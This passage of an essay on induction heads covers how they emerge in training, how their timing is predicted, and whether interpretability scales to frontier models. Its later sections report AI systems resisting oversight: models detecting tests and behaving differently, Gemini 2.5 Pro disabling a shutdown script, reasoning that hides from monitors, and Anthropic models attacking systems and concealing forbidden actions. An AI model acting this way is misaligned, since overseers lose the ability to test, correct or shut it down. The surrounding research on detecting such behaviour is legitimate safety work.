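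Their method, clamping, makes part of the circuit work perfectly from the start of training, so the model only has to learn the rest. When they clamped the whole first layer, the jump remained but took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they clamped everything except copying the label to the output, the jump disappeared and the loss fell smoothly. Roughly the same happened when the model only had to learn to match query to key. They concluded that three parts together produce the jump: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching query to key, and copying the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly overlooked the last part because copying seemed easy.

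A stripped-down version of their toy model shows how smooth parts can make a sudden whole. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose the circuit's output is their product, which should equal 1. With loss ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at the rate

bc(1 − abc).

If all three start at 0.1, that rate is initially about 0.01. Once they reach 0.5, it is about 0.22, more than 20 times as high. Each part speeds up the others, so a long plateau is followed by rapid growth. If b and c are already 1, the rate is just 1 − a, which is highest at the beginning, so there is no plateau.

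The parts also respond to different features of the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more kinds of character, copying took longer when there were more possible labels, and either change delayed the jump. This is a much better explanation than "the heads formed" because it identifies what the model must learn before the jump can happen. However, it comes from a tiny model trained on an artificial task, and nobody has done the same experiment on a large language model.

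Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, went further with an even simpler transformer. They proved that, under their assumptions, training can move its weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the model is. In practice only three of the 19 grew, and together they make an induction head. The three always emerge in reverse order of use:

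1. The output layer learns to pass on whatever the second attention layer retrieves. Untrained attention just averages the context, but the average contains a little of the right answer, so this already helps.
2. The second layer learns to match the query. It can do this because untrained first-layer attention also carries a faint trace of the previous token.
3. The first layer learns to attend to the previous token, which by now pays off quickly.

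If the context contains N pairs of items and labels, the first step takes time proportional to N and the whole process takes time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the process take about four times as long. The proof assumes that all three start at zero, that nothing else can change, and that the question always concerns the last pair. It therefore explains the order of events better than it predicts the timing in a real model.

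A plateau can also mean that the model is temporarily relying on a simpler rule that works fairly well. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes transformers trained on sequences in which each token depends on the one before, with new probabilities for each sequence. The transformers first treated all tokens as equally likely, then predicted whichever tokens were common in the context, and finally switched abruptly to predicting the tokens that had most often followed the current one. The study found evidence that the simpler rule delays learning of the better one.

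More realistic tasks seem to involve several jumps. In Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues' *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (2025), which became the conference paper *Beyond Induction Heads*, a model had to infer from examples which of three labelling schemes applied, then label an item that wasn't in the examples, so copying couldn't solve the task. Accuracy stalled at 30–40% while the model didn't use the examples, then at about 75% while it used only their labels. Labels alone help because they can rule out some schemes. For example, if an item's label must be 5 or 8, and 8 already belongs to another item, the answer is 5. Accuracy reached 100% once the model linked each example to its label.

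Minegishi and colleagues found that when a model had several attention heads per layer, as any real language model does, its accuracy rose more smoothly instead of in distinct steps, but the circuits underneath still changed abruptly. Schaeffer's point was almost the reverse, that a benchmark score may jump while the underlying progress is steady. Evaluators who look only at scores could therefore miss an abrupt change or infer one that didn't happen.

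The jump seems to come from steady accumulation during training rather than from a special batch of text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly across training. Influential samples from much earlier or later worked well when the researchers moved them into the window of the jump, and the heads kept developing even with 95% of the samples in that window masked. A developer therefore couldn't prevent the jump by finding and deleting the text that triggers it.

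### Can anyone predict when it will happen?

For induction heads, the answer is now "roughly". Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 finished training runs, on models from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

updates before induction heads emerge ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in each training batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. For the public Pythia models, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, this gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. Model size made no detectable difference. When they fitted the formula to 28 of the runs and tested it on the other seven, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, depending on which seven they held out.

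The formula is less accurate for Anthropic's small models, which used about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192, making B about 128. It predicts that induction heads form after about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported. The comparison is slightly unfair because the two groups define the moment of formation differently and Anthropic's sequences were four times as long as any used to fit the formula. Still, a safety team that needed to know when to start monitoring a model would want a more accurate prediction.

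Longer contexts can hasten or delay the jump, depending partly on whether one counts updates or tokens. By the formula, doubling the context length cuts the number of updates by about 35% but raises the number of tokens by about 30%. Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts delayed the jump. Aoyama and colleagues, discussing a similar conflict with another study, point out that a longer context gives the model more tokens and more repetition per update, but also more wrong positions to attend to. Artificial recall tasks mostly capture the effect of these extra wrong positions.

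The data also determine whether induction heads form at all. In semi-artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When recurrences made up 10% of the text, induction heads formed if the next token also repeated at least 30% of the time, but not if it repeated 10% or 20% of the time. When it repeated only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common recurrences were. They also didn't form in models trained on natural text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, presumably because so little repeats within 16 tokens.

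Predicting when an induction circuit will form is easier than predicting which heads will form it. In a transformer with three layers and one head in each, three different pairs of heads could become the circuit. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the random starting weights determine which pair does, in a way that is hard to predict. The heads in the circuit may also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters and found induction circuits within the first 2% or so of training, but the heads in the early circuit overlapped with those in the final one by only about a third. Some of the early heads later became attention sinks, which direct their attention to the first token, and stopped mattering for induction. Xu had only ten checkpoints per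 model, so the exact timing is uncertain.

None of these studies predicted when a jump would happen before a training run and then tested the prediction. The smeared-key experiment came closest to a successful forecast, since the theory implied that one-layer models would go through the phase change and they did. Singh and colleagues suggest that, because each part of the circuit forms much faster by itself, researchers might train the parts separately and estimate when the whole will appear. To do that, researchers need to know the parts already. They had worked out the induction circuit before they tried to predict when it would form, but they would have no circuit to start from for a dangerous ability that no model has yet shown.

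## Can this kind of analysis scale to frontier models and help align them?

Developers mostly judge whether a model is safe by watching what it does, which works badly if the model can tell when it is being tested and act differently. Mechanistic interpretability may offer a way around this, because researchers who understood a model's parts well enough could look directly for the computation behind an unsafe behaviour. They understand induction heads about that well, but understanding enough of a frontier model to make it safer is much harder.

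Alignment researchers particularly want to detect mesa-optimisation, in which a trained model runs its own search for ways to reach a goal. That goal emerges from training and may not be what the developers intended. In-context learning seemed a plausible place to look, because a model that picks up a task from its prompt appears to run its own learning process. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimisation. An induction head only looks up and copies, without comparing alternatives or pursuing a goal. This is mildly reassuring about copying, but it can't rule out mesa-optimisation in large models. Their evidence for those models was mainly correlational, and learning a task from examples turned out to depend more on other heads.

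### An easy task and an incomplete answer

Induction is among the easiest language tasks. A machine with two states could do it by stepping back through the text until it finds the current token, then reporting the token after it. Researchers can therefore guess the right hypothesis quickly and spend their effort checking it. But people train neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program, so whatever makes a frontier model dangerous is unlikely to be as easy to guess.

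Still, an easy task can show whether a network has any readable structure. Training produced heads with separate, recognisable jobs, though it could have spread copying across thousands of weights in a way that nobody could describe. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) suspect that networks in general have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They think the field's successes have come from the readable part, and that researchers have made little progress on the rest.

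Another worry is that researchers would have found a plausible explanation wherever they looked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that many interpretability methods, even causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Its title refers to a neuroscience demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. Induction heads hold up well against this worry. The best heads in trained models score far above chance on the induction test, and the theory correctly predicted the result of the smeared-key experiment, which is hard to do with an explanation made up after the fact.

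Still, Redwood Research's test left about a quarter of an induction head's contribution unexplained, even in a two-layer model. That gap hardly matters for teaching, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to show that a model will *never* do something, because the rare behaviour they fear could be in the unexplained part.

Safety work may not always need a complete explanation, though. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested for misaligned behaviour before release. The measured rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of contrasting prompts to get a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8%. Nanda,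 Engels and colleagues consider whether the subtraction itself made the model behave worse, but think this is unlikely.

This is a real safety result on what was then a frontier model, but it relied very little on circuit analysis. The team didn't need to know which heads or layers detect a test, or how they do it. The result therefore supports working with model internals more than it supports reverse-engineering them.

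### Cost, untidy heads and long explanations

Olsson and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows as N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters. Each removal means running the whole model again, and bigger models have more heads. Going from 13 million parameters to 13 billion multiplies N by 1,000, so the compute grows by a factor of 1,000^1.33, or about 10,000.

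A large company could pay for that if it expected to learn enough. Redundancy is a worse problem, because researchers may have to disable several heads together to see any effect, as with the four in Gemma. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, but they form about 17 million groups of four. Nobody would test them all, so researchers need a way to decide which groups are worth testing.

Researchers' time may be scarcer than compute. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, cites a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers needed months of intensive work to find the components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. AI agents could now do much of this work, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues count automated investigations among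 the field's real achievements. Agents make testing explanations less work, but someone still has to know what makes a good explanation of a component.

It is far from obvious that this kind of analysis can work for most attention heads. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines every head in GPT-2 Small and classifies at least 90% of them as polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated jobs. A head that looks simple on one task may therefore mostly do something else.

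The most optimistic recent evidence concerns neurons, the units that make up MLP layers. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seemed to do unrelated things had extended an original job. For example, one that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

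Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If it's right, MLP layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, are much less of an obstacle than people thought, but attention heads might still be hard to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that outsiders can't tell whether the methods apply to companies' private architectures, though at least some of the work probably transfers.

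Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability has a more basic problem. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They prefer to work from the top down, with methods that find patterns across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them.

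Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict. Programmers can find a bug in an operating system by reading the relevant code, even though nobody could fit the whole system into a paragraph. Induction heads also show that something enormous can have a short description. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table that an induction head uses to match tokens would have 50,257² entries, or about 2.5 billion, but the pattern that matters most is that identical tokens match. That rule is true and useful but incomplete. Redwood couldn't account for a quarter of the head's effect, which fairly illustrates Hendrycks and Hiscott's point.

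### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Anthropic has since tried this kind of analysis on a commercial model, Claude Haiku 3.5. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for exploring attention heads and uses it to study four of the model's heads. Haiku 3.5 is far more realistic than a two-layer toy model, but it was one of Anthropic's smaller models when it came out in 2024 and is now well behind the frontier.

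The tool shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. It can also break an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that researchers can associate with a concept. Luger and colleagues look for induction heads by measuring an induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. Their scores therefore aren't directly comparable with those from the standard exercise, and they are less effective at excluding simpler kinds of copying. The score also counts only exact repeats, so it can detect the literal copying that induction heads in Haiku's early layers often do, but not the fuzzy induction that is more common in its middle layers.

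One of the fuzzy heads matches rhymes. In a poem with an earlier line ending in "dream", it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so an ordinary induction head would have nothing to match. The head's QK circuit works like this:

| | Ordinary induction head | Rhyme-matching head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | the current token is X | an "ea" sound at the end of a line |
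| Key | the token just before was X | a line break just after an "ee" sound |

As in any induction head, the OV circuit copies the token the head finds, here a line break, which makes the model more likely to end the line after "gleam". Only the QK circuit is fuzzy. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

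This is the best evidence that the toy-model work carries over to a commercial model. Elhage and colleagues separated where a head attends from what it writes, and the same separation makes sense of a head that responds to rhyme. But the evidence is weaker than for ordinary induction heads, because it comes from breaking down attention scores, and Luger and colleagues don't report disabling the head to see whether the model gets worse at ending lines.

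The other three heads were harder. Anthropic had already studied how one of them helps keep track of the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of a year, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The three jobs formed separate clusters in the head's internal activity and accounted for most of the examples. This is about as tidy as a polysemantic head gets, but neither the examples nor the breakdown of attention scores had revealed a limit on which years it handles. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

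Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever the model has marked as relevant, which might be an answer, a sentiment label or something in a dialogue. The features involved differ from case to case, but the head's key weights map many of them close together, which suggests that the head does one general job. The researchers offer this as their best guess and say they don't have a description precise enough to check against new examples.

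The fourth head attends to the odd one out. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each said five cities were in one country, when one of them wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% by chance. They found the reason in the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17, on a scale from −1 to 1. After the head's query and key weights are applied, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere, so the head attends less to the country's own cities.

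The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The cause was K-composition, as in the original induction circuit. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at that position, which the later head read. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. No one could have worked this out from the words alone. Luger and colleagues still think they have explained only part of what the head does with places.

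Luger and colleagues chose the four heads themselves, so the results can't show what share of Haiku's heads researchers could understand. It's also unclear whether a head is the right unit to study. They suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads but have no confirmed example in a real language model. They also looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which can't reveal a rule like "attend to A if it's there, otherwise to B".

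Another limitation of existing tools for breaking attention layers into simpler parts is that they divide a head's output into single directions. A head can write in many directions in the residual stream, unlike a neuron, which can write in only one. The tools therefore split copying induction into many separate features, when it probably makes more sense as one behaviour. This is a bad sign for the tools, because induction heads are the attention heads researchers understand best.

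### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, with Nanda listed as first author, announced that it had moved away from trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

The team was disappointed by how little progress ambitious interpretability work had made, including its own. Sparse autoencoders left errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers removed part of a model, the rest often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. Models had also started using tools and reasoning at length before answering, which gave researchers much more to explain. And they had started to show behaviours worth studying in their own right, such as reward hacking and recognising when they were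 being tested.

The team now prefers to pick a problem that matters for safety, find a task that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers investigated by reading its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the model. The model seemed confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

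The team leaves toy models and small language models such as GPT-2 Small off its list of good places to explore, because findings there may not generalise. Researchers learned much of what they know about induction heads from such models. The team would still support a project on a small model with a convincing link to safety and a good way to measure success.

The post's authors also still see value in basic science. They describe complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven research to do. They accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but think too many researchers choose it because they enjoy it. They ask that such research end in a testable prediction. The original work on induction heads meets that standard with its predictions about random text and ablation. A commenter on the post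 objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. That is a fair reason not to demand a practical use at the outset, but it is a much weaker argument against asking for a testable prediction at the end.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring its models, though Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough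 to be the main line of defence.

Lindsey's reasons also make DeepMind's success with Gemini look harder to repeat. Reading a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down the important parts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so the company needs to find out what led to particular incidents. These are strong reasons to look inside models, but they don't require tracing a whole circuit from input to output. Anthropic's team is also still doing some basic science, now on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.
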